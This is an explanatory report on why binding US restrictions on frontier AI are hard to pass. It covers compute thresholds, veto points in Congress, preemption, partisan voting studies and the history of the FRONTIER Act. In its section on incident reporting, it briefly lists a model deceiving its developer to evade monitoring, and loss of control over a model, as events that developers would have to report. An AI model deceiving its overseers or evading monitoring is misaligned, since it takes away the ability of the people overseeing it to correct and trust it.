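# Political constraints on passing restrictions on frontier AI

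## What counts as a frontier AI restriction and where it can be stopped

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, such as the leading systems from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Since 2023, lawmakers in the United States, Britain, the European Union and Canada have proposed binding rules for the companies that build these models. Few of the proposals have become law, and most of those that did were weakened before they passed.

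A restriction is a binding duty or limit on building or releasing frontier AI models. Restrictions range from having to publish a safety plan to needing a licence. Voluntary promises do not count, and neither do the testing agreements that developers sign with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office of the US Commerce Department, because no law obliges a company to sign one.

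### Where the frontier begins

A statute has to define frontier models more precisely than "most capable", and US drafts usually do so by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to make a model. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bipartisan bill from July 2026, sets the threshold at more than 10²⁶ operations (a hundred trillion trillion) and counts later fine-tuning as well as the original training run. Heavier duties depend on the developer's revenue and AI spending. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, a "large" developer has revenue above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the past 36 months. For a "very large" developer, the thresholds are $5 billion and $10 billion.

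Compute is easy to count, but it is only a rough measure of danger because engineers keep getting the same ability out of less of it. It therefore matters who can change the compute threshold. The FRONTIER Act would let a Commerce official raise the threshold but not lower it. Under the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), a bill from the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal, the energy secretary could propose a new definition, but it would take effect only after Congress enacted a resolution approving it. That resolution would face the same obstacles as any other bill. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, a much stricter proposal from September 2026, would start at 10²⁵ operations and have a new cabinet secretary adjust the figure every year, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence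 ban*.

### From disclosure to a halt

The lightest restriction in common use is the published safety framework, a document in which a developer explains how it assesses and limits severe risks from its models. California made it compulsory with SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 29 September 2025, a year after vetoing a stricter bill, SB 1047. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes SB 53 as the country's first frontier AI safety law. The duty is easy to meet. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) gives the example of Elon Musk's xAI, which complies by publishing a bare, general document, and California has no realistic way to demand a better one.

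New York's RAISE Act and SB 53 also require developers to report serious incidents involving frontier models to the authorities. The FRONTIER Act's list gives an idea of what would qualify: theft of a model's weights (the numbers that training produces), loss of control over a model, actual harm from a catastrophic risk, or a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk. "Catastrophic" means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident.

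In an audit, an outsider checks what the developer says about itself. Illinois became the first state to require one when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, though Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the requirement starts only in January 2028. Bullock doubts that such audits will stay effective for long, because the developer pays the auditor, auditors will compete to be the least demanding, and the Illinois law gives no agency explicit power to write standards for them.

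None of these duties lets an official order a developer to fix or withdraw a dangerous model, but section 8 of the FRONTIER Act would. The commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use after finding an imminent catastrophic risk. Each order would have to list the conditions for lifting it. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, renewable only on a fresh finding. If the developer asked for a hearing, the secretary would have to justify the order. Each violation would carry a penalty of up to $10 million per day.

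Under licensing, a developer needs approval before it acts. Senators Blumenthal and Hawley proposed this in a framework that Blumenthal's office published in September 2023. Companies building sophisticated general-purpose models would register with an independent oversight body, and their licences would depend on risk management, testing before deployment and incident reporting. The senators' 2025 bill comes close to licensing. It forbids deployment unless the developer joins a federal testing programme and hands over materials such as code and weights on request, with a fine of at least $1 million a day for violations, but it does not require the model to pass the tests.

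A halt to development is the strongest restriction anyone has put into a bill. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, proposed by Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Democrat, would pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency has rules in place, and ban superintelligence outright, with prison terms of up to 20 years. The bill also includes a licensing requirement. Developers would need the agency's final approval before any public release, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

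American legislatures have so far enacted only frameworks, incident reports and audits, and only at state level. Correction orders, licences and halts remain proposals.

### How a bill becomes law in Congress, and who can stop it

A veto point is a stage at which one person or body can stop a measure. A bill in the US Congress faces four relevant veto points.

The first place a bill can be stopped is in committee. Each new bill goes to whichever committee has jurisdiction over its subject, and the chair decides whether it gets a hearing and a vote. Most bills end there without anyone having to vote against them. No single committee covers AI, so an AI bill may have to get through more than one. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that the FRONTIER Act went to both the House Energy and Commerce Committee and the House Science, Space, and Technology Committee, while the House version of the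 superintelligence ban went to a third, Oversight and Government Reform. After the November 2026 elections, some incoming committee leaders lobbied against a special House panel on AI to protect their own jurisdictions, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

A bill that clears committee then needs a place on the chamber's floor agenda, which is largely controlled by the Speaker in the House and the majority leader in the Senate. A majority of House members can force a vote by signing a petition, but they seldom do. A sponsor in the leadership therefore helps a bill greatly. For example, Semafor rated one unpublished safety bill, written by Senate majority leader John Thune and two others, the only viable option before 2027.

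In the Senate, a minority can also keep debate open indefinitely, a tactic called the filibuster. Ending debate takes 60 of the 100 votes, even though passing a bill takes only a simple majority.

Finally, once both chambers have passed the same text, the president can veto it. Congress can override the veto with two-thirds of those voting in each chamber.

Sponsors commonly use two routes around some of these obstacles. One is budget reconciliation, a procedure for tax and spending bills that limits Senate debate, so a simple majority is enough to pass them. But senators can strike out any provision whose effect on the budget is incidental to its main purpose. A requirement to publish a safety framework would probably be struck out because it involves almost no federal money. Opponents of state regulation have also tried reconciliation. *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*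 (Jung, 2026) describes how Senator Ted Cruz tried to put a moratorium on state AI laws into the 2025 reconciliation bill, but the Senate rejected the moratorium 99–1.

The other way is to attach a measure to a must-pass bill, one that Congress is expected to enact every year. The usual choice is the defence authorization, and NPR's *Democrats win full control of Congress* (2026) also counts the 12 annual appropriations bills that fund the government. A senator or president who dislikes the addition then has to weigh it against the whole bill, which makes it harder to refuse. In late 2026, Lau and colleagues report, lawmakers were trying to add limits on AI chip exports to the defence bill, with both parties' House leaders in favour. A must-pass bill still needs 60 votes to end Senate debate and can still be vetoed.

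### What a president can do alone, and how parliaments differ

An executive order directs federal agencies in using powers that Congress has granted. A president can use one to set up a testing programme, change what the government buys or give prosecutors new priorities. A president cannot use one to impose a duty on private companies unless a statute authorises it, or to spend money that Congress has not appropriated. The next president can revoke the order without Congress's approval.

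Donald Trump's December 2025 order against state AI laws ran into these limits. It called for a single national standard, but the agencies could do little beyond suing states and threatening their broadband grants. Jung, whose organisation TechFreedom often intervenes in technology policy, points out that a lawsuit can challenge only one state law at a time and that only Congress can broadly preempt state laws.

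Old statutes sometimes reach further than expected, though. An executive order of June 2026 created only a voluntary testing programme, but on 12 June the administration used export-control powers to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5 model. In practice, this forced the company to withdraw the model from the public. Bullock and the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, both call this a de facto licensing regime. Bullock also thinks the legal basis may be questionable, since Congress did not design those powers with frontier AI in mind.

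Parliamentary systems such as Britain's and Canada's have fewer points at which a bill can be stopped. The prime minister normally leads a majority in the lower house and controls its timetable, and there is no president who can veto the bill. Britain's House of Lords can delay most bills by about a year but cannot block them. A government that wants a restriction can usually pass it, so restrictions tend to be stopped early, when ministers decide whether to introduce a bill. In the European Union, the Commission proposes laws, and the elected Parliament and the member governments must both agree to them.

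### Preemption

Much of the bargaining over AI in Congress concerns laws that states have already passed. Preemption, in which a federal law displaces state laws on the same matter, comes in two forms.

Suppose one state gives developers 15 days to report a safety incident, another gives them 60, and Congress then sets a limit of 30. Under full preemption, the deadline becomes 30 days everywhere. Under a federal floor, the 60-day deadline drops to 30, but the 15-day deadline stays because it is stricter.

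The reach of federal preemption depends on what "the same matter" includes. The Great American AI Act (GAAIA), the House discussion draft from which the FRONTIER Act grew, would have displaced for three years any state law "specifically regulating" the development of an AI model. Bullock observes that no existing preemption law contains that phrase, so nobody can say with confidence which state laws would survive it. The FRONTIER Act is narrower: it would stop states from imposing new duties on transparency, audits and incident reports for catastrophic risk, but would leave alone general laws, rules on how people use AI, and laws protecting minors. Within the subjects it covers, it would still fully preempt state law, and it is aimed at the California, New York and Illinois statutes. By November 2026 Trahan, its Democratic co-author, was reworking it into a floor, and her Republican partner,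 Jay Obernolte, had not signed on, as Lau and colleagues note.

That disagreement is central to the deal. According to Bullock, Obernolte accepted real federal duties and Trahan accepted preemption in return. A floor would deny Obernolte's side most of the preemption it wanted. Full preemption would require Democrats to give up working state laws for a federal law enforced by an administration they distrust. Winning support for the state-law moratorium was harder than for either of these, because it offered essentially nothing in place of the laws it suspended.

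### The arithmetic for January 2027

The elections of 3 November 2026 gave Democrats control of both chambers of Congress from January. They will hold 56 of the 100 Senate seats (The Rio Times, *US Democrats Prepare to Take Both Chambers*, 2026). A recount in Minnesota brought them to 260 of the 435 House seats, and two Louisiana seats go to runoffs on 12 December (Los Angeles Times, *Democrat Jake Johnson wins Minnesota U.S. House district following recount*, 2026). *Democrats Have Secured the Largest House Majority in More Than 30 Years* (Lee, 2026) puts their House lead over Republicans at 87 seats or more.

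| Step | Votes needed | Democratic seats | Further votes needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass a bill in the House | 218 | 260 | 0 |
| End debate in the Senate | 60 | 56 | 4 |
| Override a veto in the House | 290 | 260 | 30 |
| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 | 56 | 11 |

These figures assume that every member attends and every Democrat votes yes. Each Democrat who votes no adds one to the last column. If Democrats win both Louisiana runoffs, the House gap on an override falls to 28. The Senate is the harder chamber because the 11 votes needed there are a quarter of all Republican senators, while the 30 needed in the House are roughly one in six House Republicans.

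The election gives Democrats control of the committees and the floor, but bills can still be filibustered or vetoed. If the president opposes a bill, the four Republicans who could end a filibuster are not enough to override his veto. Trump has promised to become "Mr. Veto", NPR reports, though he added that deals would probably follow. His stated views on AI also suggest he would veto restrictions. The Standard notes that his Executive Order 14409 rules out mandatory licensing before release, and in September 2026 he called the claim that AI will take over and destroy the world a "hoax", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). A federal licence or halt therefore looks out of reach before the next president takes office in January 2029, unless Trump changes his mind or some event persuades a large block of Republican senators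 to support one.

Milder duties have better odds, because Congress could attach them to a must-pass bill or pair them with preemption to win the president's signature. Even then, White House support is doubtful. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) described the White House as sceptical of any approach that puts strict requirements on companies. Sponsors will also have to reintroduce their bills, since every pending bill lapses when the present Congress ends on 3 January.

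### Main events, 2023 to December 2026

- September 2023: Blumenthal and Hawley propose federal licensing.
- October 2023: President Joe Biden signs an executive order on AI safety.
- November 2023: Britain hosts the first international AI safety summit.
- August 2024: The European Union's AI Act enters into force.
- September 2024: Newsom vetoes SB 1047 in California.
- January 2025: Trump revokes Biden's order.
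- July 2025: The Senate rejects the state-law moratorium.
- September 2025: Newsom signs SB 53.
- December 2025: Trump signs an order against state AI laws, and New York enacts the RAISE Act.
- April 2026: Anthropic announces Mythos, a model with unprecedented hacking abilities.
- June 2026: Trump signs an order creating voluntary model tests, House members release GAAIA, and the administration applies export controls to Fable 5.
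- July 2026: Illinois enacts SB 315, and House members introduce the FRONTIER Act.
- September 2026: Leaders of the main AI companies call for slower development, and Sanders and Casar introduce their ban.
- 3 November 2026: Democrats win both chambers of Congress.
- 3 December 2026: The Minnesota recount ends, bringing House Democrats to 260 seats.

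## How far votes, bills and speeches on AI divide the parties

The vote counts for January 2027 do not show how many Republicans would join Democrats in backing a restriction on frontier AI. Researchers have tried to measure how far AI divides the parties using roll calls, surveys of legislators, counts of bills and the text of speeches. Most of their evidence comes from US state legislatures, because Congress seldom votes on AI. Most of it also concerns bills on ordinary AI subjects such as hiring software, deepfakes and facial recognition, rather than frontier models.

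### Roll calls from 2019 to 2022

Parinandi, Crosson and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the politics and content of US state artificial intelligence legislation*, started with 181 AI bills that state legislatures considered between 2018 and 2022, of which 27 became law. For the bills that reached a vote on final passage, they collected members' votes, a total of over 1,700 across 32 roll calls.

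They then gave every roll call a party unity score. Despite its name, the score measures how far apart the two parties vote. Suppose 45 of 50 Democrats and 12 of 40 Republicans support a bill. The yes shares are 90% and 30%, so the score is 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6. A pure party-line vote scores 1, and a vote on which both parties split in the same proportions scores 0. (Read literally, the formula in the article's footnote would give a party-line vote 0 as well. That is presumably a misprint, since the authors describe the index as a measure of how differently Republicans and Democrats vote.)

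Early AI votes scored low on partisanship, but they became partisan faster than votes on other subjects. The score rose by 0.086 a year for AI votes and by 0.007 a year for other votes. In terms of the example, the gap between the parties' yes shares on AI votes widened by eight or nine percentage points each year. By 2022 the average AI vote was more partisan than the average vote overall.

The rise is steep, but the evidence for it is thin. The estimate is based on 32 roll calls over four years, about eight a year, so a few contentious bills near the end could account for much of the rise. The estimate also only just passes the usual test of statistical significance. Parinandi and colleagues offer no theory of why the rise happened and could not tell which party was behind it.

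Democrats were more likely than Republicans to vote for consumer-protection bills, but there was no clear party gap on other bills. Two people read each bill and classed it as consumer protection if it guarded the public against misuse of AI or promoted equal opportunity. A 2022 Colorado bill on government use of facial recognition counted as consumer protection, while a 2020 Utah bill that set up a partnership between universities and companies did not. Most of the other bills were about economic development. On consumer-protection bills, the estimated chance of a yes vote was 99.8% for a Democrat and 84% for a Republican, and conservative members were less likely to vote yes even after allowing for party.

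Even where the parties differed, about five in six Republicans voted yes. These votes probably understate the disagreement between the parties, because leaders rarely hold a final vote on a bill they expect to lose, and any bill that Republicans killed in committee is missing from the data.

Economic worries may also hold AI laws back. Parinandi and colleagues estimated that each extra percentage point of unemployment went with 60% to 65% lower odds of a state adopting an AI law, and each extra point of inflation with odds at least 70% lower. They suggest that legislators did not want to seem indifferent to jobs by promoting a technology that voters expect to destroy them. This is a guess, and there are reasons to doubt it. The inflation figure is national, so it has only one value a year. Unemployment peaked in 2020, when the pandemic also cut many legislative sessions short. In individual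 votes across all AI bills, the pattern reversed, and members were, if anything, more likely to vote yes in bad economic times. Many of the laws were meant to promote AI, so fewer laws does not necessarily mean fewer restrictions.

These findings are best read as history, because the data stop in August 2022, three months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. On the Niskanen Center podcast *Making AI policy* (2025), Parinandi called the study "already dated" and said lawmakers were treating AI as a fairly normal policy problem, with little attention to extreme risks.

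### What turns an AI bill partisan

Only some AI bills divide the parties in roll-call votes. *How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2026) tries to explain why, using four state laws and a survey of legislators. It identifies four partisan triggers: how sponsors define the problem, which policy tool they choose, who lobbies or testifies, and which existing policy field the bill gets attached to.

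Idaho's 2019 law on software that helps judges decide whom to release before trial illustrates the first trigger. The bill originally required proof that the software was free of racial bias, and opponents denied that such bias existed. Its Republican sponsor dropped that requirement and argued instead that the public should be able to see how the software worked. The bill then passed unanimously.

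In Illinois the policy tool mattered more to how the parties voted. A 2019 bill requiring employers to tell applicants when AI would assess their video interviews, and to get their consent, passed with support from both parties. Two years later an amendment required some employers to report the race of applicants and hires to the state. It carried no penalties, but a small group of Republicans voted against it, some because of the burden on small businesses.

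Two Colorado bills show how witnesses can affect party divisions on AI. Ten insurance associations opposed a 2021 bill on AI in insurance pricing, twelve civil rights, consumer and economic justice groups supported it, and no academics testified. The vote followed party lines. In 2022 the state considered a tougher bill to pause purchases of facial recognition by police and schools. Six academics supported it, only two industry witnesses spoke against it, and the Republicans split. Because the bill covered schools as well as policing, it was harder to treat as another fight about crime. Jacobson and colleagues call this tactic "subsystem shopping", in which sponsors look for the policy field where their bill will meet the least party resistance.

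In December 2021 the researchers emailed the survey to all 7,355 state legislators on their list, and 129 offices in 44 states replied.

| Legislators' answer | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| AI's social and ethical risks are a major concern | 76% | 70% |
| Would support privacy legislation | 70% | 61% |
| Prefer formal government regulation to softer oversight | 67% | 38% |
| Risks of police use of AI outweigh the benefits | 51% | 18% |
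| Risks of autonomous weapons outweigh the benefits | 65% | 29% |

The response rate was about 2%, which is normal for such surveys but still a problem, because legislators who answer an email about AI probably care about it more than their colleagues do. Republicans made up 65% of the sample against 54% of all state legislators, and nobody from California or Texas replied. Given these gaps, Jacobson and colleagues are too generous in calling the sample fairly representative.

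The sample is also small, with only about 43 Democrats. Even if it were random, a gap between the parties of less than about 18 points could easily be chance. The large gaps on regulation, policing and weapons are therefore believable, but the apparent agreement in the first two rows is weaker evidence than it looks, because a sample this small could miss a real gap of ten points. It could also have missed a gap on the question closest to frontier policy, whether to make companies assess the risks of certain AI products, which 45% of legislators supported with no significant difference between the parties.

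A second survey, *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025), which covered local officials in 2022 and 2023, also found that the parties disagreed more about regulating AI than about what AI would do. A Republican legislator may accept that a technology is dangerous and still oppose a Democrat's bill to regulate it.

This helps explain why early agreement did not last. Both parties could vote for a duty to notify people, but for different reasons. Many Democrats saw it as a first step, or as the most they could get, while Republicans could accept it as a light burden that also gave the technology some official approval. Jacobson and colleagues call this "pseudo-consensus". In their account, agreement narrowed once bills moved on to stronger measures, AI became tied to issues where each party already had a fixed position, and developers learned to coordinate their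 lobbying.

The account is plausible but only partly tested. The survey and all four cases date from 2022 or earlier, so they provide no evidence about later years. Colorado moved in the opposite direction, from a party-line vote in 2021 to a bipartisan one in 2022. The researchers also studied only bills that became law, which excludes any that party conflict blocked.

### Who introduces AI bills, and who passes them

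*How different states are approaching AI*, a Brookings Institution study (Dawson, Desouza and colleagues, 2025), counted 260 AI measures in state legislatures in 2025, up to late June. Democrats introduced 173, Republicans introduced 84, and three were joint. Since Republicans hold more state seats, Democrats introduced roughly two and a half times as many AI bills per member. Republicans often wrote bills to ban particular harmful uses or promote innovation, while most bills to impose sweeping duties on developers came from Democrats in states such as California and New York.

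In *Why AI policy thrives in some states and fades in others*, the same team (Denford, Dawson and colleagues, 2026) studied which kinds of state produce the most AI bills. They used qualitative comparative analysis to look for combinations of conditions that go together with many or few bills, based on 385 bills tracked for the 2025 sessions, with at least one from every state. States tended to have many bills if they had a Democratic-leaning electorate with a young population, or high incomes with a Democratic governor. They tended to have few if they had a Republican-leaning electorate, an old population with low incomes, or an old population with a Republican governor.

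Denford and colleagues conclude that states face two barriers, a lack of money and expertise and an ideological dislike of regulation. The two often occur together, which makes their effects hard to separate. Langehennig (2025), in *The Politics of AI Innovation in the US States*, counted AI bills in 43 states in 2023 and 2024 and compared the counts with each legislature's professionalism, meaning its staff, pay and days in session. California, New York and Massachusetts have professional legislatures, Democratic majorities and many AI bills, but states with professional legislatures would probably introduce more bills on any new subject. Texas, under Republican control and only 24th for professionalism, ranked seventh for AI bills, so neither party control nor professionalism fully explains the number of bills.

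The party gap is smaller when measured by laws passed. According to Tech Policy Press' *Where state AI legislation stands half way into 2026* (2026), 69% of states where Democrats held the governorship and both chambers had enacted an AI law by July, compared with 61% of states where Republicans held all three. Rich Democratic states introduce many bills but also let many stall. Denford, Dawson and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing the passage of state-level AI bills*, suspect that local technology companies persuade legislators to slow bills down, though they have no direct evidence of this. Routine bills pass most easily. Of the bills on "responsible governance", many of which concern how government itself should manage AI, 38.6% passed, compared with 15.5% of bills on transparency and trust.

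Democrats have also written most of the AI bills in Congress, but their tone may have become more critical. Heonuk Ha, a political scientist, told the Niskanen Center that Democrats sponsored about 70% of 204 AI bills from 2021 to 2024, and that their bill summaries used more positive language about AI than Republican ones. By June 2026, the journalist Anusha Mathur had sorted 256 members by their statements and bills for NOTUS's *I tried to document how every member of Congress feels about AI*. Mathur rated nearly 70% of the Republicans as positive about AI and nearly 60% of the Democrats as critical. Fewer than 15% in each party took the opposite view.

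The two results are hard to compare because Ha counted positive and negative words in summaries, while Mathur, by her own account, made personal judgements. Mathur's first version had a dozen more Democrats in the critical group. She moved them after their staff objected that their views were more nuanced, so some Democrats evidently don't want a reputation for opposing AI. Attitudes are also a poor guide to some votes. The Senate's 99–1 rejection of the state-law moratorium, for example, would have a party unity score close to zero.

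### How many of the laws bind developers

An "AI law" can be almost anything from a research grant to a ban. *Patchwork or Consensus?* (Hayden 2026), a memo for the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative think tank, covers 276 AI-related laws that states enacted from 2023 to 2025. The largest groups were 85 laws on government use of AI, including task forces to study it, and 82 on deepfakes. Education accounted for 46 and budget items for 43. Some laws were counted in more than one group.

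Only 33 of the 276 laws, or 12%, put specific duties on developers or on those who deploy AI, such as employers and clinics. Twelve states passed them. Fewer still bind developers, and only two, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, set safety rules for frontier developers. A study of AI laws in general is therefore almost entirely about laws that don't set such rules.

Hayden made the count to answer the White House, which had defended preemption with the patchwork argument that differing state laws impose costs only one national rule can remove. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, had pointed to 1,200 state bills introduced in 2026. Hayden replies that most bills fail and most laws do not regulate companies. That is a fair answer to Sacks's figure, but it does not show that the burden is small, because developers generally release the same model across the country and one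 strict law in a large state can affect what they do everywhere.

### Speeches in 33 parliaments

Party and ideology can't easily be separated in American data, because nearly all conservatives are in one party and nearly all liberals are in the other. They are easier to separate in countries with more parties. Chueri and Törnberg (2026), in *Meeting the Coming Wave*, collected 1,514,950 speeches given in 33 national parliaments, including the US Congress, between January 2023 and April 2026. A search for AI terms in many languages produced 19,411 candidates. A language model was then used to pick out the 5,317 that linked AI to work and label what each speaker wanted done. On 538 speeches that a person had also coded, the model's relevance classifications matched the person's 97.8% of the time. Its labels for the proposed responses were somewhat less reliable, but still good.

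Of the responses speakers proposed, 55.2% were enablement, meaning investment in AI or help adopting it. Regulation or restriction made up 21.8%, training 20.6%, and compensation for workers who lose out 2.3%.

Parties differed most on whether AI was a threat. Radical-left parties described it as a threat to work in about nine in ten of their speeches that took a clear view. Conservative, liberal and Christian-democratic parties described it as an opportunity in 80% to 86% of theirs. So did the radical right, even though workers exposed to automation are more likely to vote for radical-right parties. Social democrats mentioned threat and opportunity about equally often but leaned towards enabling AI rather than regulating it, while greens were evenly divided between enabling and regulating it.

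Chueri and Törnberg also found that governing parties favoured enablement more and regulation less than opposition parties of the same family, after allowing for country and year. Ministers are held responsible for economic growth and have to defend their own strategies, which may make them more optimistic about AI. But this gap was smaller than the differences between party families. The study also did not follow the same parties into and out of office, so the parties that won power may already have been friendlier to AI.

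These speeches are about AI and work, not catastrophic risk. A speech only about losing control of a powerful model would be among the roughly 14,000 candidates that the researchers excluded. Even the speeches on regulation mostly have little to do with frontier policy, and their largest topic, at 36.1%, was protection for copyright, the media and creative work. The study also measures what politicians say, and supporting regulation in a speech is much easier than passing it.

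### Party, ideology or office

Ideology looks like the best predictor of who supports regulation. It explains why radical-left and social-democratic parties differ, and why the radical right sides with business-friendly parties against the apparent interests of some of its voters. In the United States, party is a good proxy for ideology. Holding office also makes politicians more lenient, though it matters less than ideology. Two Democratic governors fit that pattern. Newsom vetoed SB 1047, and Jared Polis of Colorado asked legislators to rework his state's broad AI law after it had passed. But two governors are weak evidence, and both lead states with large technology industries, which could also explain their decisions.

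A bill's content may matter as much as any of these factors. Republicans voted in large numbers for AI bills that promoted development or required only disclosure, but resisted those that involved formal regulation or racial equity.

That last result probably applies to frontier bills too. Safety frameworks and incident reports are similar to the disclosure duties that both parties accepted, while licences and correction orders are the kind of formal regulation that most Republicans in the survey did not want. Catastrophic risk is also an easier subject for bipartisan work than racial bias, because neither party is closely identified with it yet. Hawley could work on it with Blumenthal, and Obernolte with Trahan.

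Other differences make frontier bills harder to pass than the state evidence suggests. The companies affected are few, rich and well organised, unlike the scattered developers who failed to stop Colorado's facial recognition bill. The president has also taken a side, which gives Republicans in Congress a cue that state legislators lacked in 2019. California, New York and Illinois, the three states with frontier safety laws, all have Democratic governors and legislatures. None of these studies examines votes on frontier bills separately, and three laws are too few to support firm conclusions.

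If the NOTUS figures roughly hold for the new Senate, fewer than 15% of its 44 Republicans, or six at most, are critical of AI. Six Republicans voting with every Democrat would be enough to end a filibuster but not to override a veto. Some of the six might also accept a disclosure rule but vote against a licensing requirement.

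## Case histories from the US Congress, 2025 to 2026

Congress has held too few roll-call votes on frontier AI bills for vote counts to be useful evidence, so the next best evidence is the history of individual bills. A case history can show where a measure stopped and who stopped it, but not what would have happened if that person had acted differently, or whether someone else would have stopped the measure later. This section covers three cases from 2025 and 2026: the moratorium on state AI laws, the FRONTIER Act and a group of controls on chip exports.

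### The state-law moratorium

On 22 May 2025 the House passed President Trump's tax and spending bill by 215 votes to 214. One clause would have barred states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. The vote is poor evidence of support for that clause, because the bill was more than a thousand pages long and members were mainly deciding on taxes and health spending. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican who voted for the bill, later admitted that she had not known about the clause and would have voted no. Her switch would have defeated the bill, but party leaders would probably have dropped the clause to keep her vote.

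Senate Republicans took the bill through budget reconciliation, but a plain ban on state AI laws had too little effect on the budget to qualify. Ted Cruz, who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, therefore made the ban a condition of federal broadband grants, so that a state enforcing AI laws would lose money. The Senate's parliamentarian, who advises on its rules, accepted a version tied to a new $500 million fund. This weakened the ban, since a state could keep its laws by turning down the money. Opponents still feared that the wording put at risk another $42 billion that states were already expecting.

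Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, worried about how the moratorium would affect her state's law protecting musicians from AI copies of their voices. She and Cruz agreed to shorten the moratorium to five years and exempt some laws on children and artists, provided those laws did not burden AI too heavily. A day later she abandoned the deal because she thought the exemptions were too weak. She then joined Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, in moving to strike the clause. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it on 1 July 2025, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

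Reconciliation made the moratorium easier to propose but also easier to remove. Under that procedure, any senator can force votes on amendments before the final vote, and an amendment to strike a clause needs only a simple majority. Republicans held 53 seats, so four of them could remove the moratorium if every Democrat voted with them.

Some of the 99 senators who voted to remove the moratorium, including Cruz, had supported it. Once it was clearly going to lose, they had no reason to go on record for it. It had been close to passing a few days earlier.

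The vote also did not show support for restrictions on frontier AI. A yes vote left existing state laws in place, but most of those dealt with subjects such as deepfakes and government use of AI, and no state had yet enacted a frontier safety law. Democrats who wanted strict rules for developers could vote the same way as Republicans who only disliked Washington overruling their states. Blackburn did not oppose a national rule in itself, and in December 2025 she announced a bill, the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act, that would combine one with protections for children and artists.

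House Republican leaders tried again in November 2025, this time through the annual defence bill and with Trump's public backing. They gave up in early December after members of both parties objected. This failure is harder to interpret than the first because the negotiations were private and there was no roll call. But unlike the reconciliation bill, the defence bill needed 60 votes in the Senate, which gave Democrats a say.

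The reconciliation route is now closed too. Defense Daily's *Vought Says Reconciliation No Longer A Path* reports that in December 2026 the White House budget director, Russell Vought, ruled it out for the following year because it had depended on "Republican-only votes". Vought was discussing defence spending, but a new moratorium would face the same problem.

### The bargain in GAAIA

The moratorium offered its opponents nothing in return, and Jay Obernolte, who had supported it, began looking for a Democrat who would accept preemption in exchange for concessions. Bullock writes that this took months. Lori Trahan agreed after Anthropic announced Mythos, and she said she supported the bill because of Mythos's hacking abilities. She and Obernolte released the bill, GAAIA, on 4 June 2026 with two more members from each party.

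The *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* from Lori Trahan's office lists the draft's main duties, which would fall on frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Each company would have to publish a safety framework and follow it, report serious incidents to CAISI, and hire a licensed "independent verification organization" to check its compliance and the adequacy of its framework. Fines could reach $1 million a day. CAISI would get $100 million a year for three years to run the system.

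In exchange, the draft would bar states for three years from regulating how companies develop AI models. It also included smaller provisions that seem designed to attract each party. Employers would have to disclose when AI was a substantial factor in mass layoffs, and the Commerce Department would study whether government pressures AI companies to limit speech.

The draft's breadth made it hard to advance. It ran to 269 pages and covered scholarships, teacher training, cybersecurity and workforce statistics as well as safety. According to Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, it could have gone to as many as eight House committees as a single bill. Any of their chairs could have held it up. The sponsors therefore split it into separate bills, 11 by Saxena's count, and sent each to the committee responsible for its subject.

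The bills sent to the House Science Committee cleared it in July, but none had reached the floor by mid-September. The safety rules and the preemption went into the FRONTIER Act. Splitting the draft left two committees able to block the safety rules, down from as many as eight. It also separated those rules from the research grants and scholarships that might have won them extra votes. Obernolte hoped to recombine the bills for a floor vote in December.

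### What changed in the FRONTIER Act

The sponsors of the FRONTIER Act spent seven weeks revising its safety provisions before introducing it on 23 July. The revisions made some duties stricter but applied the strictest outside review to fewer companies.

| Provision | GAAIA draft, June | FRONTIER Act, July |
|---|---|---|
| Who must publish a safety framework | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | Those with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years |
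| Who needs a licensed outside assessor | The same companies | Only those with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at risk | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are at risk |
| Emergency power to suspend a model | None | Yes, for limited periods |
| State laws displaced | Any "specifically regulating" model development, for three years | New duties on transparency, audits and incident reports for catastrophic risk |

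The new revenue test would cover laboratories that spend billions on training but have little to sell yet, while GAAIA would have left such laboratories out.

The FRONTIER Act would also require two kinds of outside check. Every large developer would need an annual audit of whether it had followed its own framework. The largest would also need an assessor to judge, at least every six months, whether the framework was good enough. Under the bill text from the U.S. House of Representatives, a framework is good enough if its mitigations make a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. That standard leaves a lot of room for judgement, because a company that expects its model to cure diseases could argue for accepting a considerable risk.

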